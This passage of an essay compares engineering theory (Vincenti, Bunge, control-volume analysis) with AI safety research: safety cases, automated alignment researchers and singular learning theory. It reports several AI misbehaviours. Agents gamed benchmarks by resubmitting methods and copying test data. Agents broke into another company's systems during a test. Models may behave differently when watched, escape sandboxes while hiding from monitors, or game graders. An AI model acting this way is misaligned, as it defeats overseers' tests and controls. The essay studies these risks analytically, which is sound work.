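Vincenti divided the history of control-volume analysis into four periods, which Gray (2008) summarises in *Why the Balance Principle Should Replace the Reynolds Transport Theorem*. Until about 1910, people used control volumes only occasionally, usually without saying so. Daniel Bernoulli used one in 1738 to find the force of a water jet on a plate. Between 1910 and 1945, Ludwig Prandtl and his students made the method systematic. Engineering professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then generalised it. By 1953 one of them, Ascher Shapiro, had derived equations for mass, momentum and energy that also covered compressible gases. After about 1955 the method spread through engineering education and practice.

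Vincenti compared textbooks and found that engineering books on fluid mechanics and thermodynamics taught control-volume analysis explicitly, while physics books on the same subjects mostly did not use it. Physicists usually follow a fixed quantity of matter, to which the basic laws apply directly. In its lecture notes, the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering (2000) warns students that those laws do not apply directly to a control volume, because the fluid inside keeps changing, so they need to add corrections.

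Vincenti attributed the difference to the work engineers do. Fluid passes continuously through a turbine or propeller, so each portion of it would be very hard to follow, and the designer often needs only the total force or power. Many engineers also have to solve such problems routinely. In a passage reproduced in LibreTexts' *Preface*, he called control-volume analysis "an explicit method of bookkeeping for the various flow quantities". He added that it organises knowledge by physical laws instead of by familiar problems, which helps engineers recognise the same kind of problem in an unfamiliar device.

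This explanation is plausible, and Gray provides some further support for it. Chemical engineering textbooks derive the equations differently, perhaps because chemical engineers often deal with mixtures, for which the other derivation is easier to use. But Gray also connects the spread of the usual derivation with a movement in the 1950s and 1960s to make engineering courses more scientific, so practical needs are not the only influence on textbooks. Comparing textbooks also shows who found the method worth teaching, which is weaker evidence about who was able to invent it.

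### Vincenti's six categories and Bunge's scheme

Vincenti sorted design knowledge into six categories. The examples and the comparison with Bunge in this table are only one way to apply them:

| Vincenti's category | Example | Place in Bunge's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | A propeller works like a set of rotating wings | No clear place |
| Criteria and specifications | The thrust required at take-off | Part of the goal of a rule |
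| Theoretical tools | Control-volume analysis | Substantive theory |
| Quantitative data | Durand and Lesley's curves | Data |
| Practical considerations | Which wood keeps its shape | Technological rule if it rests on a law, otherwise craft |
| Design instrumentalities | Knowing how to go about a design | Operative theory if someone makes it general, otherwise skill |

Theoretical tools and quantitative data fit Bunge's scheme best because he counted both theories and data as technological knowledge. The other categories fit less well because much of what they contain is neither a theory nor a rule derived from one. Bunge's account of what engineers know is therefore incomplete, but this does not refute his account of where their theories come from.

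Vincenti's list may also have a gap. *Methods as a Form of Engineering Knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025) argues that knowledge of methods belongs in none of the six categories. Methods here are explicit procedures for getting a result, such as a standard way of listing how a product might fail and how serious each failure would be. The argument also applies to control-volume analysis, which consists partly of instructions to draw a boundary, list what crosses it and add up the forces. Like Bunge's rules, these instructions are neither true nor false, so they have a weaker claim to be a theory than the equation for the momentum in a region, which is either true or false.

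### Theories as clusters of models

Cuevas-Badallo understands engineering theory more broadly. She follows the philosopher Ronald Giere, who regards a scientific theory as a cluster of models. A model must resemble some real system closely enough in the respects that matter for its purpose, but it need not be exactly true of anything.

Her main example is strength of materials, which engineers use to calculate how loads stretch, bend and break the parts of machines and buildings. She examined textbooks published between 1930 and 1981. Their authors treat a material as continuous and uniform, although they know that it consists of atoms and crystals, because the parts they care about are so much larger. They reduce real parts to a few simple shapes, such as beams and plates, and relate the load to the stretching by Hooke's law:

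σ = Eε

Here σ is the force per unit area, ε is the stretch as a fraction of the original length, and E is the stiffness of the material. For steel, E is about 200 billion pascals, so a stress of 100 million pascals stretches a one-metre rod by half a millimetre. The textbooks then add corrections for real conditions such as holes, temperature and repeated loads. Where Hooke's law doesn't hold, engineers replace it with a curve measured for that material.

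Cuevas-Badallo concludes that engineers build theories in much the same way as other scientists but choose between them by different standards. They will give up simplicity, breadth and consistency with physics to get a model they can apply. They often prefer a range of safe values to one exact value, and try to avoid surprising results, which a physicist might welcome. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, likewise describes research engineers who combine experiment with theory to judge how well a theory will work in design.

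The difference may be smaller than she suggests, because physicists also ignore what does not matter for their purposes. As she notes, they often treat solid bodies as perfectly rigid, which is no more accurate than treating steel as continuous.

On this account, control-volume analysis is a theory. The momentum equation is its general principle, and the calculations for propellers, pipe bends and water jets are its models. Durand and Lesley's results come closer to being a theory than they did before, because each wooden propeller represents every full-size propeller of the same shape. But they include no principle that relates shape to thrust the way Hooke's law relates load to stretching, so nobody could derive the curve for a 49th shape from the other 48.

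Her account is less helpful for judging whether a theory is new. Robert Hooke published his law in the seventeenth century, long before the textbooks she studied. An engineering theory can have its own models and standards and still take its central principle from earlier science.

### Whether control-volume analysis is only rearranged physics

The derivation of the thrust formula used only Newton's laws and careful accounting. Gray proposes to derive all such equations from the balance principle: the amount of something in a region grows by what is created there plus what flows in, minus what flows out. He thinks this needs no proof, since students already use it to keep track of burger patties in a restaurant. One could therefore say that engineers made no discovery and only arranged known physics conveniently.

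But a new concept, like Shannon's channel capacity, can count as new theory even when its consequences follow from accepted laws. The control volume is a region of space that has its own equations for mass, momentum, energy and entropy, even though the matter inside it keeps changing. Nobody used this idea systematically until about 175 years after Bernoulli's calculation, which suggests that it was less obvious than it looks now. It also let engineers analyze devices that had not existed when the physical laws were discovered.

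But the delay is not very strong evidence, because physicists may have had little use for a general method. Bernoulli and Froude solved their problems correctly without one, so specialists could already solve particular problems with known methods. The general method also implies no new facts about how air or water behaves, whereas Griffith's theory made new predictions about cracks.

Control-volume analysis had a mainly practical aim, although the work at MIT served design indirectly, by training engineers. The general equations are a theory, because they cover a whole class of devices and explain where the forces on them come from. They went beyond the theory available at the time only by providing a new concept and more general statements. Anyone who requires new predictions about nature will say that they did not go beyond it at all. Even on the more generous view, the case does little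 to undermine Bunge's position, because he expected engineers to produce substantive theories like this one, which they derived from Newton's laws.

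## What kind of research AI safety is

The engineers who developed control-volume analysis could start from Newton's laws, which everyone accepted and which apply equally to air, water and steam. AI safety researchers have nothing comparable for neural networks. They disagree about whether to look for such laws themselves, use whatever machine learning theorists find, or work without them, and part of this disagreement is about what kind of research AI safety is.

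### A field defined by its aim

According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) in *What Is AI Safety?*, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power, tests of whether a chatbot will explain how to make dangerous chemicals, and proposals to license large models. It also includes research on biased algorithms and breaches of privacy, which many safety researchers have treated as marginal. It excludes work with other goals, such as getting justice for people an AI system has already harmed.

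Two arguments support defining AI safety by its aim. The first is that a definition should explain why such different projects belong together, and their shared aim does this. The second is that a definition should help to reduce harm, because the boundaries of a field affect which projects get money and which experts politicians consult. A funder who rejects a project for using the wrong methods may reject something that would have worked.

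Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument is weaker than it looks. They compare imaginary research communities, and the one that follows their definition chooses projects by how much harm it expects them to prevent, so it would do well almost by definition. Real funders have to guess how much harm a project will prevent, and if they guess badly, they might do better with a cruder rule such as "work on catastrophes".

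A field defined by its aim doesn't need a theory of its own. Doctors share the aim of preventing and treating disease, and they use theories from chemistry, physiology and statistics. Medicine has no single theory that covers both broken legs and infections, and AI safety is no more likely to have one that covers both privacy breaches and power-seeking machines. But medical research such as Pasteur's has still produced theories, which biologists with no interest in medicine now use. AI safety research may also produce new theories, even if none of them unites the field.

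### Safety as a branch of engineering

Safety engineers identify the ways in which a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend changes that reduce the total risk. Many people think AI safety researchers should do the same. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who define AI safety by its aim of preventing harm, point out that this view differs from their own only if it means that safety engineering has distinctive methods and that research counts as AI safety to the extent that it uses them.

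Much of the field fits this description. Researchers are estimating and improving reliability when they test whether a network still works on distorted images or build detectors for unusual inputs. The description does not cover the argument that almost any ambitious goal would give a machine a reason to acquire resources, because no engineering method could establish it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the engineering definition arbitrarily excludes such work. They add that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to the harm that autonomous AI agents might do.

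By contrast, Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, describes AI as the latest in a series of technologies that people learned to make safe. She argues that aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity all follow the same principles: redundancy, continuous monitoring, and technical standards combined with rules that people revise as evidence accumulates. She answers the objection that today's fixes won't work on a superintelligent system by saying that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps.

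She also says that each of these technologies "spawned their own specialized science". These sciences matter more to the question of where theory comes from than the principles the technologies share. Aircraft inspectors and drug regulators both monitor for problems, but predicting when a wing will crack requires fracture mechanics, and predicting how two drugs will interact requires pharmacology. If AI safety develops as these fields did, calling it engineering is a reason to expect new theory from it.

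### What 383 papers contain

Kasirzadeh's argument draws on *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025). They searched two large databases for papers about AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not present safe AI as a motive, or were too specific to one application, which left 383.

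The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that make a classifier learn badly. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, including agents rewriting their own code or resisting correction. Only a few papers discussed human extinction directly.

Most of the research was practical, with about two-thirds of the papers proposing or testing concrete ways to reduce a risk, according to Kasirzadeh. The largest category of methods was algorithms tested on data. Others included simulations of agents learning to act safely, frameworks for finding weaknesses in existing systems, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. About 10% of the papers (some 38) presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, for example that an error stays below some bound. Many of these papers included no experiments,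 and the algorithms tested on data often lacked such proofs.

These figures show what safety researchers do, but not how often they produce theory. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call a paper theoretical if its conclusions come from proofs, philosophical arguments, literature reviews or untested frameworks, and applied if they come from data. So a literature review counts as theoretical even if it contains no new theory, and a paper that establishes a general law by experiment counts as applied. Griffith's paper on cracks would be hard to classify because it contains both a derivation and experiments.

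The choice of search terms also affected the result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and machine learning, so the search was bound to find many papers on noisy data. By its own account, the review mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much of the field's work first appears, and its search ended on 1 November 2023. The review is good evidence that a large body of peer-reviewed safety research resembles reliability engineering, but weaker evidence that the whole field does.

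### Present systems and thought experiments

Safety researchers who worry about future systems disagree about what counts as evidence. Some think like engineers: they look for problems that present systems already have, even in a mild form, and ask which will get worse. Others think more like philosophers: they ask what a very advanced system would do, using thought experiments even when no existing system resembles the one they imagine.

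Engineers and philosophers often worry about the same problem for different reasons. Both might worry about giving AI systems the wrong objectives, the engineer because of what recommendation algorithms have done to social media, and the philosopher because of Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine, which pursues the goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else. They can also disagree about which problems are central. The engineer sees a self-driving car's failure on an unfamiliar road as a central safety problem, while the philosopher may expect more data to fix it and worry instead about tasks for which people could not supply the right answers even in principle.

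Relying only on experiments or only on thought experiments is risky. Larger networks have gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, so a researcher who studies only present failures may miss new kinds that appear later. But a thought experiment leaves out most of the details of real systems, and those details may matter. The results of experiments on present systems may also apply more widely than the philosophers expect. Carnot combined the two approaches. Nobody could build his ideal engine, but he could check what it implied against measurements of real gases and steam, which is rarely possible with arguments about superintelligence.

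People also disagree about which research should count as alignment research. Classifying it by its effects is difficult because people can seldom foresee what a discovery will be good for, and safety researchers disagree about which effects are good. It can instead be defined as research that studies the worst a system might do rather than its average performance, and that tries to understand the cognition inside a network as well as its behaviour. The second feature has a parallel in psychology, where behaviourists studied only what people and animals do, until others showed that this couldn't explain achievements such as understanding a new sentence.

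This definition makes the search for general understanding part of alignment research. The drawback is that "alignment research seeks theory" becomes true by definition. If we instead defined alignment research by the researcher's main goal, nobody could tell from a paper alone whether it qualified. Someone who simply finds neural networks fascinating, as Langmuir found surfaces, might also discover more than someone who is anxious to make them safe.

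### Whether the field needs a paradigm

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in 1962 that a mature science has a paradigm, meaning accepted examples of good research that scientists model their own work on. These examples combine laws, theory, applications and instruments. Some people call AI safety "pre-paradigmatic" because its researchers share no such examples. In 2022, for instance, some were designing machines that would learn what people want by observing them, while others were trying to work out what an agent is. They had few shared concepts and no agreed way to tell whose approach was working.

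On Kuhn's account, a paradigm would give the field:

- training for new researchers
- a way to tell which facts are worth measuring precisely
- well-defined problems, with criteria for choosing among them and confidence that they have solutions
- methods, and standards for judging a solution
- quantitative laws, predictions and explanations

A specialist in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, generally knows what types of result to expect from a new paper and why they matter. But a reader of an alignment paper often has to be persuaded first that the problem is the right one to study.

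Kuhn also thought that scientists rarely find quantitative laws by measurement alone, because they need theoretical commitments to know what to measure. If he was right, AI safety will have to settle its basic concepts before it finds laws. The propeller tests fit this view, since Durand and Lesley produced excellent curves but no law relating a blade's shape to its thrust. Carnot's work fits it less well. He had his father's theory of machines as a model, but the theory of heat he inherited was wrong, and thermodynamics, the science his result now belongs to, did not yet exist.

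Kuhn's scheme may also be a poor fit for AI safety. He wrote mainly about sciences that aim at discovery, whose researchers are free to choose problems they expect to solve. Safety researchers have to work on whatever makes AI systems dangerous, even if it might have no solution. If they adopted a paradigm too early, they could end up working on well-defined puzzles while the dangerous problems remain. The term "pre-paradigmatic" describes the field's disagreements fairly well, but researchers may not have to resolve them before they can make systems safer.

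### Substantive and operative theories of AI

In Bunge's scheme, machine learning theory would be substantive, and a theory of supervising or testing AI systems would be operative. Bunge drew this distinction decades before AI safety was a field, so applying it here is an extrapolation. Singular learning theory, which relates learning to the geometry of a network's possible settings, would also be substantive, as would theories of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. The theory of debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, would be operative. Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, is harder to place because it concerns ideal reasoning.

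Operative research can make some progress without a theory of networks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a method called sandwiching, which tests ways of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. Suppose a model knows more medicine than a layperson but less than a doctor. The layperson tries to get reliable answers from the model using some technique. The doctor then checks the answers, so nobody has to look inside the model to run the test. If the technique works in many such cases, researchers hope it will also work where no expert exists.

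But the hope assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. An airline's planners can work out how many spare aircraft they need without aerodynamics, partly because engines don't fail more often when nobody is monitoring them. An AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A theory of testing then has to include an explanation of when models do this, and that explanation is a claim about networks. Bunge thought operative theories take little from science except its method, but that seems less true when the thing people act on can respond to how they supervise it.

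Theorists can sometimes avoid this difficulty by assuming the worst. Cryptographers, for example, prove that a code is secure against any attacker with limited computing power, whatever the attacker's plan. A theory of supervision could likewise allow for any behaviour the model is capable of. Researchers would not need to explain the network, but the guarantees might hold only if the supervisor did more than anyone could manage.

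### Automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence of how much people can achieve in alignment without new theory. The researchers had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, try to correct ten faults in small language models, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training.

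For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and explained it in a short paper. Another AI system checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents repeated this process many times and could see one another's methods and scores.

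The score for one benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closed half of each gap would score 0.5. One that closed 90% of one gap and 10% of the other would score √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, although its ordinary average is also 0.5. This discouraged methods that worked on only one benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

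The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal for each fault. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts.

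The agents used existing theory, since they read the literature and had to give reasons for each method. But methods were selected by their scores, so a method could win even if the explanation in its short paper was wrong, which is the situation Bunge warned about. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea didn't help either. For these ten faults, practical success apparently required little new theory. The agents produced effective training methods, which are closer to Bunge's rules than to a theory, or closer to craft where no known law explains them.

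Like the propeller experimenters, the agents varied a design and measured what happened. But Durand knew which ratio to keep the same when he went from a 3-foot model to an 8-foot propeller. Chen and colleagues had no such rule for networks, so they had to test the larger models. Instead of relying on a rule, developers may be able to repeat the search at each size. In further experiments, agents worked directly on models with 32 and 72 billion adjustable numbers. Other agents trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and its scores for the ten faults came close to those of the released model. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour, so a company has little commercial reason to wait for a theory.

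This substitute for theory works only where somebody can measure the fault. People had already given deception a testable definition, stating something the model privately knows to be false, and had built benchmarks for it. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues chose these faults because they are measurable, unlike the problem of supervising a system whose answers nobody can check. They also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others imitated the benchmark in their training data. The researchers could exclude these runs because they could recognise the cheating, which they might not be able to do in a task where human judgement is itself unreliable.

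### Safety cases

The strongest practical demand for theory in AI safety may come from safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or release.

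Some researchers argue that nobody can make a good safety case for a very advanced AI system without more basic research. They divide the field into applied and basic research. Applied research includes training a model on people's ratings of its answers and testing a model's outputs without looking inside it. Basic research includes the study of what agents are, singular learning theory, superposition, and scaling laws, which describe how a network's performance improves with its size and training data. Companies and governments mostly pay for applied work because they want quick results. The researchers propose what Stokes called use-inspired basic research, with future safety cases as the intended use.

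The argument relies on a comparison with nuclear power. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the designers of a new reactor to show that serious damage to its core would happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can test this by waiting, so engineers list the sequences of events that could damage the core and calculate how often each would happen. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years, the main cooling system then fails one time in 100, and the backup fails one time in 50. All three would happen together once in 500,000 years (100 × 100 × 50). The engineers add up the frequencies of all such sequences, but they can trust the total only if they understand the physics well enough to know that they haven't missed an important sequence and that one cause won't disable both cooling systems.

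The same calculation is much less reliable for an AI model. Suppose a developer runs a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model gets out in one attempt in 100, and a monitoring system misses one escape in 50. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 5,000 succeeds unnoticed. But a model clever enough to get out may also be good at hiding what it is doing. If the monitor misses half the escapes, one attempt in 200 succeeds unnoticed. To choose between these estimates, the developer needs to know how a model's ability to escape is related to its ability to hide.

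More testing only partly solves the problem. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. Running that many may be feasible, but the tests also have to resemble the tasks the model will meet in use, and the model must not behave differently when tested. A safety case therefore needs a reason to believe that behaviour in tests will carry over to other situations, which a well-supported theory of generalisation could supply.

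In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its models more safely, two months after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

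Most of the recommendations are procedures that any careful engineer would recognise, such as cleaning training data, keeping records that agents cannot alter, and automatically pausing a model that does something alarming. At least one, the recommendation that the automated graders scoring a model should not see its written reasoning, depends on a general claim about how networks learn. If the graders saw the reasoning, the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good to them, which would make it less useful to anyone monitoring the model. In Bunge's terms, this is a rule that needs a law to justify it. Researchers may be able to support the law by experiment, but with a machine learning theory that implied it, they would also know when to expect exceptions.

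The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that the guidelines, if fully implemented, would be far ahead of current practice but might still not be enough. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within the limits of a task. The decision needed no theory, because a bad test result can be reason enough to hold a model back, but a good result is much weaker evidence that a model is safe to release.

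*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that safety cases had become one of OpenAI's processes by November. A company can write a safety case without a theory of why its model behaves well if it relies mainly on containment, by cutting the model off from the internet and watching what it does. OpenAI relies heavily on both measures during training. They still require assumptions about what the model can do, but fewer about what it will try to do. OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gets wider access. The people writing the safety case then have to explain why the model will behave well in untested situations, which is hard without such a theory.

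## Singular learning theory applied to AI safety

Singular learning theory is a candidate for a theory of generalisation, and it existed long before anyone wanted it for a safety case. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has spent more than two decades developing it, and his main account is a book from 2009. The theory concerns statistical models in which many different settings of the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) do the same thing. Griffith had to produce a theory because the existing one failed, whereas safety researchers began with a finished theory and had to find out whether they could use it.

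### Why classical statistics fails for neural networks

Fitting a straight line to data means choosing two numbers, the slope and the height. Each pair of numbers gives a different line, and any small change to the best pair makes the fit worse. Statisticians call such a model regular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different choices of numbers always produce different predictions and the predictions respond to a small change in any direction. A model that breaks either condition is singular.

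Neural networks break both conditions. Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the number going into such a unit and halving the number coming out leaves the network's output the same. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses this example to show that infinitely many settings can give the same function, since any positive factor works in place of two.

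Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by half its number of parameters, d/2. This is reasonable for a straight line, but for a neural network it counts many parameters that make no difference or that matter only in combination with others.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe replaced d/2 with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. In the simplest example, a model has one parameter, w, and its loss (the measure of error) is lowest at w = 0 and rises by w² away from it. The increase stays below a small tolerance ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2). The exponent of ε is the learning coefficient, so λ = 1/2.

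If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. With a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. The second model is simpler in the sense that specifying a good value of w takes less precision.

With more parameters, the width becomes an area or a volume. For a loss of u² + v², the good settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, which is again half the number of parameters. For (u + v)², any change in u that v cancels leaves the loss alone. The good settings form a strip whose area is proportional to ε^(1/2), and λ is only 1/2 although there are still two parameters. A parameter with no effect at all adds nothing. (For some models the volume also contains a logarithmic factor, which matters less.)

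*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values of λ and the loss for a tiny network that compresses six features into two dimensions. A solution that represents five of the features has a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.069. Representing the sixth feature fixes three more parameters, which raises λ to 8.5 and lowers the loss to 0.048.

### How λ decides between solutions

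A Bayesian learner gives every possible setting a starting probability and then raises the probability of settings that predict the data well. Watanabe showed that after n examples, the total probability of the settings around a particular solution depends mainly on its free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss and log is the natural logarithm. The probability is proportional to e^(−F), so the learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy. If two solutions have the same loss, it favours the one with the lower λ.

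Suppose instead that a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50:

| Examples | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,100 + 92 = 1,192 | 1,000 + 461 = 1,461 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 11,000 + 115 = 11,115 | 10,000 + 576 = 10,576 | Complex |

The first term grows in proportion to n and the second much more slowly, so accuracy eventually matters more. Here the switch happens at about 43,000 examples.

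### Why safety researchers took it up

Two networks can get the same training score and still behave differently on other inputs. For example, if people rate a model's answers and are right about every training question, a model that has learned to tell the truth will score the same as one that has learned to say what raters believe. The two will differ only on questions the raters get wrong.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues for theory on the grounds that developers program neural networks indirectly, without knowing how the training data lead to the behaviour. It points out that most alignment methods work by changing these data, whether developers choose example conversations or collect people's ratings. Developers directly control only the data, which shape the structures that form inside the network, and those structures determine what it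 does in new situations.

Free energy makes the worry more precise. Suppose the complex solution in the table follows a long specification of good behaviour with all its exceptions, and the simple one is a shortcut that is right most of the time. Even if the specification were perfect, so that only the intended behaviour had the lowest possible loss, a Bayesian learner with 10,000 examples would settle on the shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a model to fit on a phone also trades accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

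This argument shows how training could go wrong even with good data, but not that it usually does. It holds only if the misaligned solution is simpler than the aligned one. That is plausible for a crude shortcut, but a model that deceives its raters has to keep track of what they can check, so it may well be more complex than an honest one.

Watanabe warned in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics and Machine Learning Theory* (2024) that checking the parameters of a singular model, such as a neural network, cannot show whether it has learned what its designer intended, because no parameter has a unique role.

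Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect some readers to reply that trial and error has worked well so far. They answer with the example of the steam engine, as does Hoogland (2025) in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Engineers first built engines by tinkering, but accidents multiplied as pressures and temperatures rose, and on this account people then needed thermodynamics to run engines safely. The comparison is a fair warning about extreme conditions, but it somewhat overstates the historical role of theory, because engineers can't use Carnot's limit to predict when a boiler will burst.

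*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists open problems in how training shapes generalisation. AISI wants to know whether learning coefficients measured during training could predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty, and help distinguish training runs that end in different kinds of solution. If researchers could forecast when a model is likely to start scheming, developers could intervene "before harm is done and before money is spent". Singular learning theory is one of many approaches in the agenda, which also covers scaling laws, the choice of training algorithm and ways to supervise models.

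### Estimating λ for a large network

Watanabe's definition was of little direct use for this, because mathematicians can derive λ for only a few kinds of model. It also described the whole space of settings, whereas a safety researcher wants to know about the one network that training produced. Lau and colleagues therefore defined a local learning coefficient, which uses only the settings near a given solution, and found a way to estimate it:

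1. Start from the trained network and record its loss, L₀.
2. Take many small steps. Each step reduces the loss on a few examples, adds random noise, and pulls the settings back towards the start.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited, and call it L₁.
4. Calculate λ ≈ (n / log n)(L₁ − L₀).

Randomly moving a simple network's weights hardly raises its loss, so the estimate is low. With a million examples, n / log n is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 gives a λ of about 72. The formula also gives the right answers for the one-parameter examples. If a sampler draws w with probability proportional to e^(−tw²), where t = n / log n, the average of tw² is exactly 1/2. Replacing w² with w⁴ in both expressions gives an average of 1/4.

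Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which are simplified networks whose true λ is known, and found it accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. They then tested it on ResNet18, an image classifier. Training choices that raised accuracy on new images, such as larger steps and smaller batches of examples, also lowered the estimated λ, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. This is encouraging because the estimates differed even between networks with the same training loss. But nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar networks.

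### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the estimator to track a language model of about 3 million parameters as it learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. They estimated λ at many points in training, placed a boundary between stages wherever the λ curve briefly levelled off, and looked for changes in the model that matched the stages.

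| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Parts of the network that look back at the previous token took shape |
| 8,500–17,000 | Parts that continue a repeated pattern took shape |
| After 17,000 | Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change |

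The parts that formed in the third and fourth stages work together. If a text has mentioned "Sadi Carnot" and "Sadi" appears again, they let the model predict "Carnot". Researchers already knew about this mechanism, but the λ curve showed when it formed without relying on that knowledge.

Training runs from other random starting points went through similar stages, and a second, smaller network that learned a regression task also had five stages. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after drawing the stage boundaries, which makes a match easier to find, and they did not establish that changes in λ cause changes in the model. In the usual account of free energy, a lower loss can offset a higher λ, so λ should rise as the loss falls, but it fell during the third stage. A fall in λ at a constant loss would also reduce free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation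 an open problem.

AISI hopes λ will give advance warning of transitions, but nobody has yet used it to predict one before it happened, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. The review reports that people have mostly matched changes in λ to known events after training had finished.

### Changing the training data on purpose

If data shape a network's structure, one could try to work backwards from a desired behaviour to the data that would produce it. *Patterning* (2026) introduced this method, called patterning, on small networks and artificial tasks. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Many reward models score long, heavily formatted answers above correct ones.

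Wang and colleagues sampled settings near those of the trained reward model, as in estimating λ. If the settings that do badly on one training example also tend to do badly on questions where the correct answer is the plainer one, giving that example more weight in training should improve the model on those questions. They estimated this effect, called a susceptibility, for each of 74,508 training examples, calculated new weights for the examples, and retrained the model.

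Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the correct answer was the plainer one, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where it was the longer or more formatted one. Overall accuracy barely changed, as one would expect if the model now relied less on style. The same weights also worked on a smaller and a larger model of the same family without recalculation.

The one bad side effect was that accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on some questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. Because each weight belongs to a particular example, Wang and colleagues could trace much of the drop to a small class of examples in which the rejected answer was a short refusal.

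This is a practical success, but weaker evidence for the theory. As Bunge would have pointed out, a method can work even if part of the theory behind it is wrong. The closest published method, which doesn't use singular learning theory, gained up to 13.2 percentage points on a different model, compared with 14.2 here. Wang and colleagues also chose the intervention's strength by trying several values, and they acknowledge that the approximation behind the weights may not hold at the strengths they used.

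### An outside test on a billion-parameter model

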